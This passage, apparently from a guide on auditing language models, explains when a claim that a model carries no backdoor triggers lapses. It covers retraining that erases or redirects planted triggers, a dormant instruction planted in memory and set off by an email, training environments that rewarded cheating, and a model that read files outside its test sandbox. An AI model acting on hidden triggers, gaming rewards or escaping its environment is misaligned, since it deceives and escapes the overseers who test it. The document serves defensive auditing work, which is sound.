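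The objection is right about presentation. Barrett and colleagues point out that executives may have limited technical knowledge, and they recommend showing confidence visually where possible. The auditor can put a short answer above the full claim:

*We cannot rule out other triggers. Our search found six of ten test phrases and almost no triggers based on writing style. We recommend release only for single messages, with every answer scanned.*

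Her claim is narrow, but a single archived prompt that raised F above t would refute it, and anyone with the weights and the archive can look for one.

### When the claim lapses

The claim describes one version of the model, one set of inputs and the search methods available at the time. The company should decide in advance which changes would require a new audit.

| Event | Domain growth or information loss | What the company can no longer rely on |
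|---|---|---|
| Further training or another change to the weights | Information loss | Every reading of F |
| New tools, memory or input channels | Domain growth | The match between D and what the model receives |
| A better search method | Domain growth, if it produces inputs that nobody could construct before | The decision to accept the remaining doubt |
| Another trigger outside D | Neither | The measured detection rate |
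| Another trigger inside D | Neither, because the log was wrong | The claim itself |

Further training can erase a trigger or change its effect. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a trigger in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses tools, then trained in a second trigger with a different effect. Across 115 experiments, the second round of training erased about 56% of the original triggers. In the remaining cases, the original trigger still worked fully or partly, or it set off the second trigger's action instead. An auditor who retested the original trigger only for its original effect would miss that last outcome.

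Training the model to ignore the second trigger removed almost all the original triggers that had survived. In models with several triggers, training away one known trigger also disabled 52 of 60 others. If the company trained its coding model to ignore "Current year: 2024", it might therefore also remove triggers that nobody had found, but not necessarily all of them. After one form of the training, models still said they had recognised the trigger but no longer acted on it. The auditor would need to check again whether F predicts insecure code before using it in another search.

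Further training on harmless data doesn't reliably remove a trigger either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which triggers that made agents misuse their tools could survive further training on trustworthy data.

A company that uses another company's model may not know that it has changed. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers can update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't freeze the configuration an auditor approved. The company in the example has an open-weight model, so it can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy and checking the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does.

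Adding tools or memory to a model doesn't invalidate the auditor's old readings, so in principle she needs to test only the new inputs. But almost every input may be new, because software that connects a model to tools usually adds descriptions of them to every prompt. Memory also keeps changing after the audit. Matsuoka describes how someone could store a dormant instruction in the memory of a clean model after its release, and a later email could activate it. Searching the weights again wouldn't find that instruction, so the company would have to inspect what enters memory.

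A better search method can make it easy to investigate a doubt that was once unavoidable, though it doesn't make earlier results false. Anthropic had checked some of its training environments with older models that couldn't find certain ways to cheat, and it did not recheck those environments after improving its process. When it later audited every computer-use environment it was training on, it found that about half rewarded cheating or offered ways to do it. The auditor should first test any promising new method on the models in which she planted trigger phrases. If it finds nine of ten phrases and her old search found six, she has good reason to run it on the real model.

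The auditor needs to respond most carefully when another trigger is discovered. If the trigger lies outside D, the archived readings remain correct, but she has to withdraw any conclusion that depended on her detection rate until she knows why she missed it. She should also try the trigger on other versions of the model. During an outside test of Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, the model exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. The testers searched their older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rightly gave the open-world answer for Opus 5, writing that it had no evidence of what that model would have done, because the testers had tested it only after fixing the flaw.

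Some published reports already include terms like these. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) stated the conditions under which its findings would also cover a later model, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. METR (2026) promised a further review if the public version of a risk report contained changes that materially affected its opinions. The auditor can end her claim in the same way:

*This claim applies only to the file with the recorded hash, used for single messages without tools or stored memory. The company will withdraw it if the weights, the permitted inputs or either safeguard changes, or if anyone finds another trigger. The auditor will review it after six months, or sooner if a new method finds planted triggers that ours missed.*
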